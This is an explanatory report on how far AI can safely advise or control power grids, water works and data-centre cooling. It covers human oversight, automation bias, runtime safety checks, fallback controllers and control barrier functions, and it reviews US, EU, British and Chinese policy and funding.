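In Ohio in 2003, an hour passed between the loss of the first major line and the point where the cascade became unstoppable, so an operator would have had time to consider a recommendation to cut demand. In Spain in 2025, the grid collapsed within 24 seconds, so an operator who needed 30 seconds to read and approve a recommendation would have been too late to prevent the blackout.

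Approval can also take so much effort that people stop using the tool. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, reports that its operators hardly used software that recommended which reserve power to activate when supply and demand diverged, partly because they doubted that a machine could do the job better and partly because using it took so long. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, it introduced an automated version that selects and activates the cheapest offers itself, while operators regularly check the results.

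This is supervised active control on a national grid. Swissgrid's account shows that AI control is possible there but not how well it works, because the company is describing its own product and gives no figures for savings or mistakes. The task also suits automation, because the software chooses among offers that suppliers have already made, and a slightly poor choice would probably cost money rather than cause a blackout.

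Even with enough time, people may approve bad advice because they trust the system too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

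If control-room staff behaved like the very experienced group, they would approve more than half of the AI's dangerous recommendations. They may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found such over-reliance and four that didn't, but the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. On the other hand, a real tool would make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, which could make its users less alert.

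The way a tool presents its advice can make human supervision more effective. In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used automated advice more accurately when they could see the reasoning behind it, but showing them how confident the system was had no net effect. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. Operators who must choose between plans can't simply accept a single recommendation, although they may still always pick the first one.

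### Supervision during action

When the AI acts by itself, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and take over. Alarms are supposed to help the operator notice problems, but they can easily make it harder.

Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. That gives about 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If one real event occurs each year and the model catches it, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real. An operator who spent three minutes checking each alarm would need five hours a day. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.997% of the time but would miss the real event.

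Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% leaves one false alarm a day, which an operator could investigate. But if engineers do this by making the model less sensitive, it may miss the real event.

Emergencies create the opposite problem. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a major grid disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, most of which may result from the same fault. It adds that operators must be able to perform some vital tasks that are so rare they may never do them in a whole career.

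AI control would add to those rare tasks. If a model sets the chlorine dose correctly for three years, the operator who has to take over in a storm may not have set a dose by hand in all that time. Operators could stay in practice by running the plant by hand one day a month, which would give up about 3% of the AI's savings (12 days out of 365). Those days would mostly have ordinary weather, so staff would also need a simulator to practise for storms.

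### What happened in simulated control rooms

Human-factors researchers disagree about how much automation weakens supervision. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supports the view that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that people perform worse and know less about what is going on when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the 18 studies tested real operators in complex workplaces.

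Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, using either manual procedures or one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. With more automation, the crews scored higher on situation awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant. They handled the failure no worse, and their workload did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

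The result is encouraging because the participants and setting were realistic, but it doesn't show what happens when the automation itself is wrong. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. They also argue that the awareness test covered which plant measurements were important rather than their current values. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled the failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them more out of the loop. The point about the valve is hard to dismiss, even though Wickens and two co-authors had helped develop the lumberjack model and so had a reason to defend it.

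Experiments with AI advice leave a similar gap. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues put 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, such as a failed pressure controller. Everyone had the same procedures on screen, but only one group also had an AI system that named the likely cause and recommended a response. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI support reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness.

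A second paper from the same project, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), also found better performance and less workload. But it differs on awareness, and warns that operators' awareness may fall as they come to depend on the guidance. Both papers are evidence that good advice helps. The more important test for deciding how much AI control to allow would give operators a system that had been right for months and then made a dangerous mistake, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce.

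### Language-model assistants

Most AI assistants for grid operators still only advise. California's outage-review tool, which Stewart and colleagues described as a pilot, is now in production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that its agents analyse more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decisions.

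Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the tool. According to the account, staff spend a combined 40 hours or so a day reviewing more than 700 new outage requests, or less than three and a half minutes on each. A reviewer with so little time may read only the AI's summary, which would make human approval a weaker check than it seems. The account doesn't include how often the agents miss a problem or how often reviewers overrule them, and both figures are needed to judge whether the review works.

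The German research organisation Fraunhofer presented an assistant called GridCompanion in April 2026. According to VDE (2026), it helps control-room staff with their analyses without intervening in the grid.

Developers also try to avoid using language models for calculations. In the design that *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls "solver-in-the-loop", the language model interprets the request and a conventional power-system program calculates the power flows. This prevents invented numbers, but the model can still choose the wrong calculation. If an operator asks about the northern line and the model selects the north-western one, the program will return accurate results for the wrong line.

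### Checking each action against physics

Software can make a similar check before every action, much faster than a person can. Suppose two lines carry 60 and 45 MW, and each can carry up to 100 MW. If an AI controller proposes disconnecting the first, a simulation calculates that the second would have to carry 105 MW, and the software rejects the action regardless of how the controller arrived at it.

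*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a safety check on a small simulated grid. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The check simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Each run began with a forced line outage and lasted up to 200 steps.

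| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled survival, but lines in the second row still reached 114% of their limits, probably because an outage can overload the grid by itself and doing nothing doesn't fix that. A check that only rejects actions can't provide one that does. The two-level controller, which chose from a restricted list of actions, rarely needed correcting.

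These results deserve caution because, on a larger simulated grid, every version survived the full 200 steps, including the one with no check. The paper also still contains a note to replace its figures, which suggests nobody checked it carefully before publication.

Detailed checks can be too slow for operations. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, finds that a simplified calculation is fast enough for managing overheated lines, but that full alternating-current calculations remain too slow for tools that reconfigure the network during the day. The simplified method ignores changes in voltage, so it would not detect the kind of collapse that hit Spain and Portugal.

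### A simple controller that takes over

Another approach, the Simplex design, keeps a simple trusted controller ready to take over from the AI. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could use complex software without having to trust it. At the water works, it would have three parts:

- The AI model normally controls the inlet valve, perhaps filling the tank when electricity is cheap.
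- The PLC has an ordinary program that can always bring the water back to a safe depth.
- A small monitoring program reads the depth every few seconds and hands the valve to the PLC if the water gets too close to a limit.

The monitor must hand control to the PLC early enough for the PLC to keep the water within the limit. Say the limit is 3.9 metres, the tank has an area of 200 square metres, and the inlet can deliver up to 200 cubic metres an hour. At full flow, with nobody using water, the depth rises by 1 metre an hour. The valve takes six minutes to close, so the depth could rise by up to another 0.1 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at 3.8 metres or lower. Engineers would also make it wait until the depth has fallen well below that, perhaps to 3.5 metres, before giving control back, because otherwise control could keep switching back and forth.

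Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor, the PLC program, the sensor and the valve work, which they can do in the usual way. As long as the model cannot change those parts, the vendor can make it as complicated as it likes and retrain it every month without invalidating the proof.

A fallback like this requires a safe action. Closing a tank's inlet is safe for several hours, but an overloaded grid may have no action that is always safe, since disconnecting one line can overload another.

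### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the AI alone until it gets close to a limit and then takes away all its control. A control barrier function instead tightens the restrictions gradually. Engineers first define a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive when the plant is safe. The safe set is every state where

h(x) ≥ 0

For the tank, h can be the room left below the limit, 3.9 minus the depth. The controller may then take only actions that satisfy

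dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast the room is changing, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The water may rise quickly when there is plenty of room left, but the permitted speed falls as the room shrinks. At the limit the right-hand side is zero, so the room can't get any smaller and the water can't rise past 3.9 metres.

Suppose engineers choose α(h) = 0.5h per hour. In a tank of 200 square metres, the room shrinks at (inflow − outflow) ÷ 200 metres an hour, so the condition becomes

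inflow ≤ outflow + 100 × h

If customers are using 60 cubic metres an hour, the software enforces these limits:

| Depth | Room left, h | Highest permitted inflow per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m | 0.8 m | 140 m³ |
| 3.5 m | 0.4 m | 100 m³ |
| 3.8 m | 0.1 m | 70 m³ |
| 3.9 m | 0 | 60 m³ |

If the AI commands a flow of 120 cubic metres an hour when the depth is 3.1 metres, the valve carries out the command. At 3.5 metres, the software reduces the same command to 100, changing it only as much as safety requires.

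A second function can keep the tank from running empty only if the equipment is powerful enough. If a burst main drains 300 cubic metres an hour and the inlet can deliver only 200, no setting can stop the level from falling. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe set that the plant can stay inside.

### How the guarantee fails

The proof holds only if the tank behaves as the equations assume, and it may not. Suppose the software assumes an outflow of 60 cubic metres an hour, but the real figure is 40 because a factory has closed. At 3.9 metres the software still lets in 60, so the water keeps rising. The water stops rising only at 4.1 metres, where the formula permits an inflow of 60 + 100 × (−0.2) = 40, and by then it is 20 centimetres above the guaranteed maximum. Engineers could allow for this error by setting the limit at 3.7 metres, but they would lose 40 cubic metres of storage,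 enough for 40 minutes of normal demand.

Research on water treatment often leaves this problem for later. *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024) reports improvements from a simulated controller, but acknowledges that it assumes the model predicts the real plant precisely.

A false sensor reading is worse. If the depth sensor sticks at 3.5 metres, the software keeps allowing an inflow of 100 while 60 flows out. The water rises by 0.2 metres an hour, passes the limit after two hours and keeps rising, because the software still calculates that the level is safe.

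Two remedies from earlier examples help here. The float switch would still close the inlet because it doesn't use the faulty sensor, and checking the depth against the flow meters would expose the stuck reading within an hour. Simplex and physical checks on actions also rely on measurements, so they are vulnerable to faulty sensors too.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes limits on actions, which a controller can guarantee by construction, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. For example, software can guarantee that it never commands a valve to open more than halfway, but it can only predict whether a tank will stay below 3.9 metres, because the level also depends on how much water the town uses.

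### Tests of learned controllers

The best-known early example is data-centre cooling. In 2016 Google reported that it had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40% with recommendations from a neural network. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts critics' objections that nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced the result. In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind let the system control the cooling directly. They checked each instruction twice, once in the cloud and once in the building's own control system.

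Later tests have reported smaller savings. The same 2026 paper cites a 2025 result in which a learned controller saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that corrected unsafe actions before carrying them out. It broke temperature limits far less often than one that was only penalised for doing so in training, and it still saved substantial power, so safety limits don't have to eliminate the savings. But the paper also finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

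Incentives restrain an AI controller less than fixed limits do. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), a learned controller adjusted 17 devices that change the voltage at transformers. In 2,605 of 10,000 simulated cases it moved all 17, which causes unnecessary wear. Rewarding it for leaving equipment alone reduced the number of movements but didn't cap it. A rule in ordinary software could cap movements at, for example, five at a time, although five might sometimes be too few to correct the voltage.

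For power grids, much of the research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023. Entrants' software had to keep a simulated grid running, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections. A planning method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, won in 2022, but systems that used no machine learning also placed in the top three several times.

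Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) improved that method in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, using a simulated grid with 14 substations. Each test lasted up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks if a step is five minutes. With nobody operating it, the grid survived 10.5% of that time on average, about three days. With a basic learned controller, it survived only 1.1%. The best method without planning reached 91.8%, and the improved planner reached 98.4%.

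That is a big improvement, but 98.4% is still far below what a real grid needs. If collapses were equally likely at any time, that score would mean a blackout about every two and a half years. The simulated grid is much more fragile than a real one, so this isn't a forecast for any utility. The planner searches through simulated futures before acting, and Zetto and colleagues tested it in the same simulation framework, so the score can't show how well it would cope if the simulation were wrong.

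Work following the competitions has shifted towards software that advises operators. According to LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software, an assistant for grid operators called AINETUS uses the competitions' simulator. AINETUS comes from a European project whose partners include TenneT and the French grid operator RTE. The project has also designed tests of operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. Software that competitors built to run a grid alone may therefore first be used in control rooms to suggest actions to operators.

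Published trials of machine-learned control at full-scale waterworks are hard to find, even though a water tank is one of the easiest things to protect with a simple limit.

### Where limits help, and what they cost

AI control is easiest to prove safe with engineered limits when the process is slow, a few sensors measure everything important, the physics is well understood, and a simple fallback exists. The table compares some tasks on these four conditions.

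| Task | How easy is it to prove a limit works? | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank | Easy: depth is measurable and the inlet can close | Some storage |
| Cooling a data centre | Fairly easy: the old controller can take over | Some energy savings |
| Adjusting voltage | Mixed: easy to cap movements, harder to predict voltages | Some accuracy |
| Dosing chlorine | Harder: the right dose depends on the water | Extra chlorine |
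| Switching lines in an emergency | Very hard: there may be no safe fallback | Speed or flexibility |

A minimum chlorine dose shows the drawbacks a simple limit can have. In the earlier storm, the works needed to add 4 milligrams per litre and the model added 2.5. A minimum of 2, the normal dose, would not have helped. A minimum of 4 would have protected the town, but on ordinary days it would double chlorine use, leave three times the usual amount in the water and give the AI little to decide. A better fallback would raise the dose whenever a second chlorine meter at the outlet read too low, though some poorly treated water might already have left the works.

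A limit also has to be more reliable if the AI triggers it often. Suppose the float switch fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old controller needed it once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 10,000 years. If an AI model that fills the tank close to the brim needs it every month, the tank would overflow about once in 83 years, which is 120 times as often with the same switch. Utilities should record how often a limit intervenes, and treat frequent interventions as a fault in the model even if nothing has gone wrong.

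Operators can collect some of that evidence before giving the AI any control. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a sequence for data-centre cooling that starts with simulated guardrails and tests on real hardware. The AI then runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and the software only records what it would have done, before it gets supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the system. Shadow mode can reveal how often the AI would have hit a limit, without putting anyone at risk. It can't show how the plant would have responded, because the old controller was still running it. For example, if the AI would have let the tank fall to 1.5 metres on Monday, its decision on Tuesday should start from that level, but it will start from the real tank's level of 3.1 metres instead.

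## What have governments concluded, and what does waiting cost?

Like the utilities, governments mostly welcome AI for forecasting and advice but urge caution about direct control. The US government has published several documents to this effect since 2024 while also paying to speed up adoption. Its auditors found that its agencies had hardly tried to estimate how likely AI is to fail. The benefits are almost as poorly measured, which makes it hard to say what a utility loses by waiting.

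### The first US assessments

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. The Department of Energy assessed the energy sector with help from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and published a summary in April 2024. According to the department's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), the summary described ten broad sets of uses for AI and four kinds of risk: accidental failures, attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and tampering with the AI software supply chain.

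The assessment concluded that AI could improve nearly every aspect of the sector and that good practice could mitigate most of the risks, provided that someone kept the guidance up to date. But it described autonomous control of critical energy systems as unlikely in the near term, because errors could be so serious. That forecast has been fairly accurate. The exceptions, such as Swissgrid's automated activation of reserve power, are limited to narrow tasks under supervision.

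The Department of Energy promised an updated assessment by the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether one appeared. The department's description of AI-FORTS, its current programme on AI and energy security, mentions neither the original assessment nor an update.

Also in April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued safety guidelines that drew on the assessments from all sectors. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly to support functions that were already partly automated, and that they expected more complex functions to follow. This is one of the few official statements about adoption that cover water as well as power, but it does not give separate findings for each sector.

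### Risk assessments that left out the likelihood

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked all 17 sector assessments against six steps that a useful risk assessment should include (GAO, 2024, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*).

| Step | Assessments that fully did it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
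| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Details such as sources, in two |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 of 17 | A measure combining likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | The whole step, in one |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 0 of 17 | The whole step in ten, part of it in seven |

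Suppose a water assessment describes a dosing error by an AI model that could make 5,000 people ill. If the error is expected once in ten years, the average toll is 500 people a year, and no sensible utility would install the model. If it is expected once in 10,000 years, the average is one person every two years, and the model could easily make up for that by preventing ordinary dosing mistakes. An assessment that leaves out the likelihood doesn't show which case applies. The break-even calculation for the AI tool that might cause a blackout also left it out.

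The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that they had little data on how their sectors used AI, and that uses were changing quickly. DHS's template also didn't include likelihood. A better template would fix only that last problem, because an agency required to enter a percentage would enter one even if it had nothing to base it on. GAO didn't identify the sectors, so the public can't tell whether the one assessment that included likelihoods covered energy, water or another sector.

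GAO asked DHS to correct its guidance quickly. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. GAO's tracking page still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS said a wider review of federal infrastructure policy had paused the work.

### What is left of the 2024 policies

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before a second round of sector assessments was due. The revocation removed the instruction to repeat the assessments every year.

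DHS had published a broader framework in November 2024. It proposed voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Alejandro Mayorkas, then homeland security secretary, said it was up to companies to adopt them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. CISA officials told GAO that the framework covered how much harm AI could do but, again, not how likely that harm was.

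In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the AI Safety and Security Board, which had advised on the framework. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended the council through which agencies and infrastructure companies had worked together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, CISA told the council's members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name".

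A utility can still choose to follow the 2024 framework, but it must follow the rules on security, safety and water quality, most of which contain little about AI.

### Advice from seven countries

The most detailed official advice now is the joint guidance that CISA and its partners in six other countries published in December 2025. It has four principles, which the town with the tank on the hill could apply like this:

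- **Understand AI.** The operators learn how the model can fail, and keep the skills to run the tank without it.
- **Consider whether AI suits the job.** Before buying a model to fill the tank when electricity is cheap, the town checks whether a simple timer would do.
- **Set up governance and assurance.** Somebody is responsible for the model, and the town tests it on spare equipment before connecting it to the real valve.
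- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** The town logs what the model reads and does, and the PLC takes over if performance falls below a set threshold.

The second principle is more sceptical than much of the writing about AI in infrastructure. CISA tells operators to consider established technology before anything more complex, and to decide in advance what success would mean. In its hypothetical example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and false alarms are rare. A company that set such targets before buying could tell a year later whether the tool had worked.

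The agencies advise operators to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for industrial equipment. They don't ban it, and where AI does change control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or readings from other sensors that would bring in a person.

That advice works for the tank, which takes hours to fill, but not for an event like the Iberian blackout, where a person had 24 seconds to respond. For emergencies, CISA is presumably relying on its other recommendation, that every process using AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Together, the two recommendations suggest using conventional automation for fast decisions and supervised AI for slower ones. This division is reasonable, but it leaves no obvious place for the fast AI control that some researchers are trying to build.

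The guidance is firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants because they can invent answers. It is less clear how this applies to an operator who asks an assistant whether a pump is safe to restart and follows its answer. If the operator checks nothing else, the language model has in effect made the safety decision, even though a person formally made it.

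CISA also advises buyers to demand that vendors disclose any AI in their products, let the operator turn the AI off, and say whether the product works without a constant internet connection. This is useful because a controller that a utility bought for other reasons can include AI.

The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure, that existing technical standards for AI were written mostly with office IT in mind, and that it's unclear whether methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Yet they also tell operators to verify continuously that AI meets strict safety rules. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't explain how to do this for a learned controller.

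### Britain, the EU and China

The cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed the same guidance, so their governments mostly agree with the US about engineering. They differ more in what they do beyond giving advice.

The EU has turned part of the advice into law, although the AI Act's duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. Britain relies on existing regulators. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on using AI responsibly in May 2025. The guidance explains how companies can meet their existing duties and creates no new ones.

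In September 2025 China's economic planning commission and its energy administration published a plan for AI in energy. By 2027 they want at least five specialised large models in serious use in industries such as power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with at least ten demonstration projects. These are goals, so they don't show whether Chinese grids already let AI control more than American ones do. A state-owned grid company that must report progress also has a reason to overstate it.

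### Public money for faster adoption

The US government also promotes AI in the grid. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI, on 24 November 2025, nine days before CISA and its partners advised caution about using AI for control. The two policies are compatible as long as Genesis mostly funds research, planning and advice, which is what most of its grid work has involved so far.

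The federal government was also promoting AI in the grid before the current administration took office. On the same day as its 2024 risk assessment, the Department of Energy released *AI for Energy* (2024), a companion report on how AI could help modernise the grid. Both administrations have wanted more AI in the grid, though they agree on little else about energy. The previous one aimed for a clean-energy economy by 2050, while the current one wants American dominance in AI and cheaper power.

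In February 2026 the Department of Energy set 26 challenges for Genesis. For the grid, its *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) calls for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improvements of "up to 10 percent" in cost and reliability, which would include an improvement of only 1%. The accompanying technical document gives the figure as "at least 10%", as quoted in POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. Americans pay roughly $500 billion a year for electricity, so a 10% saving would be worth $50 billion and a 1% saving $5 billion. The 10% figure is a target that nobody has achieved yet.

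The technical document also attributes slow adoption to the utilities, which hold the important data but have little tolerance for risk, little capacity for research, and a regional focus. The department proposes combining the utilities' data with the national laboratories' expertise and test sites, including a test range for critical infrastructure in Idaho.

By October 2026 Genesis had 297 projects across all fields, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes the grid tools it funds, which are meant to help manage operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. The only Genesis challenge about water is to forecast how much will be available, chiefly for energy, so it does little for a town's treatment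 works.

Some of the work involves control. Microsoft has a $60 million partnership with the department that uses AI to automate the control of nuclear reactors and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories, according to Larson (2026) in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*. The national laboratory NLR also lists "control and operations support" as a possible use of the large grid models it is helping to build. A laboratory is a good place to try AI control, but success there wouldn't by itself satisfy a commercial plant's regulator.

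AI-FORTS is a security programme with three parts: defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and protecting the AI that energy companies install. The third part is closer to CISA's concerns than anything else in these programmes, because it covers AI used to operate energy systems as well as AI used to defend them.

Money spent on Genesis isn't available for other research. Its director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

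### Twenty years of calculations in two months

The clearest example of what AI might save is a planning tool called GridFM. When someone wants to connect a new power station or data centre, engineers have to calculate how much power each line would carry, and repeat the calculation for every line or generator that could fail. Gil gave an example from Texas in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. It has about 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible failures and 10 patterns of daily demand, each divided into 288 five-minute steps:

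1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288 ≈ 11.5 billion calculations

Gil says the scenarios in the Texas study would take 20 years to run with conventional software. GridFM is a surrogate model, which learns from conventional simulations and estimates new results without the full calculation. The team expects it to be 100 times faster, which would cut 20 years to a little over two months. The goal for the next version is a billion scenarios a day, enough to finish the Texas study in under two weeks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives the budget as $14.2 million over three years, with partners that include several New York utilities.

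These are forecasts, but they are more believable than most because engineers can check this kind of tool with relatively little computing. If GridFM flagged 1% of the cases as possible overloads, conventional software could recheck all of them in about ten weeks. Engineers could also recheck a random sample of three million cases that GridFM had cleared, which would take about two days. If none turned out to be an overload, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of the cleared cases were overloads.

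That would be better evidence than almost any AI controller has, and it would take days instead of centuries. An error rate of one in a million cleared cases would still mean about 11,000 missed overloads in a study of this size, and the conventional software also has errors. But planners have years to find a mistake before anyone builds a power station based on it.

### What do slow connections cost?

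Faster calculations speed up a project only if calculation is what delays it. According to grid operators' figures reported by Gil, 80% to 90% of applications to connect to the grid contain deficiencies. The department is developing AI agents to help applicants find these deficiencies before they submit, which could let some studies start up to a year sooner.

A hypothetical solar farm needs five years to go from application to operation: one year correcting its application, six months waiting for calculations, and three and a half years on permits, contracts and construction. If AI eliminated the year of corrections and made the calculations 100 times faster, the farm would open in about three and a half years. Speeding up the calculations further would save less than two more days. AI would save no time if the farm also needed a new power line that took six years to build.

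Catching the errors in the applications may not require AI either. An online form could catch some of them by rejecting a missing voltage or an impossible power rating. The case for an AI agent is stronger for errors that such a form can't detect, such as a site plan that contradicts the equipment list.

Rising demand for electricity makes delay more harmful. Gil says the department's supercomputers once drew 30 to 50 megawatts, whereas some planned AI data centre projects would need 10 gigawatts. Stewart and colleagues argue that the choices facing planners are growing beyond what people can process unaided, and that this could leave people unable to understand a grid they can run only with AI. Because much of the new demand comes from AI, a government could also reduce the problem by slowing the construction of data centres, though the US government does not want to.

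The government is also spending on remedies that don't depend on AI. In March 2026 it announced about $1.9 billion for upgrades such as replacing the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power, according to the Department of Energy's *Speed to Power*. That is more than 130 times GridFM's budget. AI can help choose which lines to upgrade, but workers still have to install the new wires.

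### Losses from worse forecasts and weaker defence

Idaho National Laboratory is unusual in having analysed the consequences of not using AI, such as the larger outages and slower repairs that could result from worse fault detection. It rated these consequences, but the ratings can't be converted into hours or dollars.

The value of better forecasting is easier to estimate. CSIS explains that better forecasts a few hours or days ahead help operators schedule reserves and avoid rolling blackouts. If a more accurate forecast let the operator of a 50-gigawatt grid keep 500 megawatts less in reserve, and reserve cost $10 per megawatt per hour, the operator would save about $44 million a year. The $10 price is invented, and the operator would save money only if the new model reduced the worst forecasting errors.

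The security argument for adopting AI quickly is that CISA expects AI-enabled attacks on industrial systems to increase. But published counts of the intrusions that AI monitoring has stopped at utilities are hard to find, and an ordinary login was enough to protect the industrial systems in Monterrey. A utility whose controllers are still connected to the internet would lose more by delaying their disconnection than by delaying AI. Even so, utilities have little reason to delay a read-only detector.

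A utility that postpones an official AI assistant may also end up with more staff using unofficial ones. Staff at nearly all the Australian operators in the CSIRO study were using AI without approval.

### Which benefits has anyone measured?

Very few of the benefits that governments and vendors cite are measurements.

| Claimed benefit | Source | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Outage processing in California cut from six hours a day to 30 minutes | OATI | The vendor's report of a working system |
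| 536 outages prevented in Louisiana | Stewart and colleagues | A relayed report that mixes AI with other automation |
| Connection studies start up to a year sooner | POWER Magazine | Forecast |
| 20 years of simulations in two months | POWER Magazine | Forecast |
| Grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster | Department of Energy | Target |
| Electricity cost and reliability 10% better | Department of Energy | Target |
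| Nuclear plants ready in half the time | POWER Magazine | Target |

The California figure is the closest thing to a measured benefit for grid operators, though it comes from OATI, which sells the software. Saving five and a half hours a day adds up to about 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, or more if several people were working during those six hours. That is useful but modest, and the figure measures only speed. If the software led reviewers to miss one dangerous combination of outages a year, the grid could be worse off despite the time saved.

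None of the figures in the table comes from a trial that compared control rooms or districts using the AI with similar ones that weren't. Such trials would be practical for advisory tools. A utility with 40 maintenance districts could give a failure-prediction model to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare outages between the two groups after a year.

### When does it pay to wait?

In a hypothetical example, a utility can install an AI tool now or wait two years to see how it works elsewhere. The tool has an 80% chance of being good and saving $2 million a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it saves nothing and causes one costly failure before the utility removes it. If the utility waits, it learns whether the tool is good and installs it only if it is. The table gives the average gain over ten years.

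| What a bad tool would cost | Install now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $15.8 million | $12.8 million |
| $100 million | −$4 million | $12.8 million |

The utility should install a tool now if a bad one would cost less than $16 million, and wait if it would cost more. A tool that sends crews to inspect transformers falls below that limit, because if it is bad, the crews inspect healthy ones. A tool that opens breakers by itself could cost far more if it is bad, so the utility should wait, even though the chance of getting a bad tool is the same in both cases.

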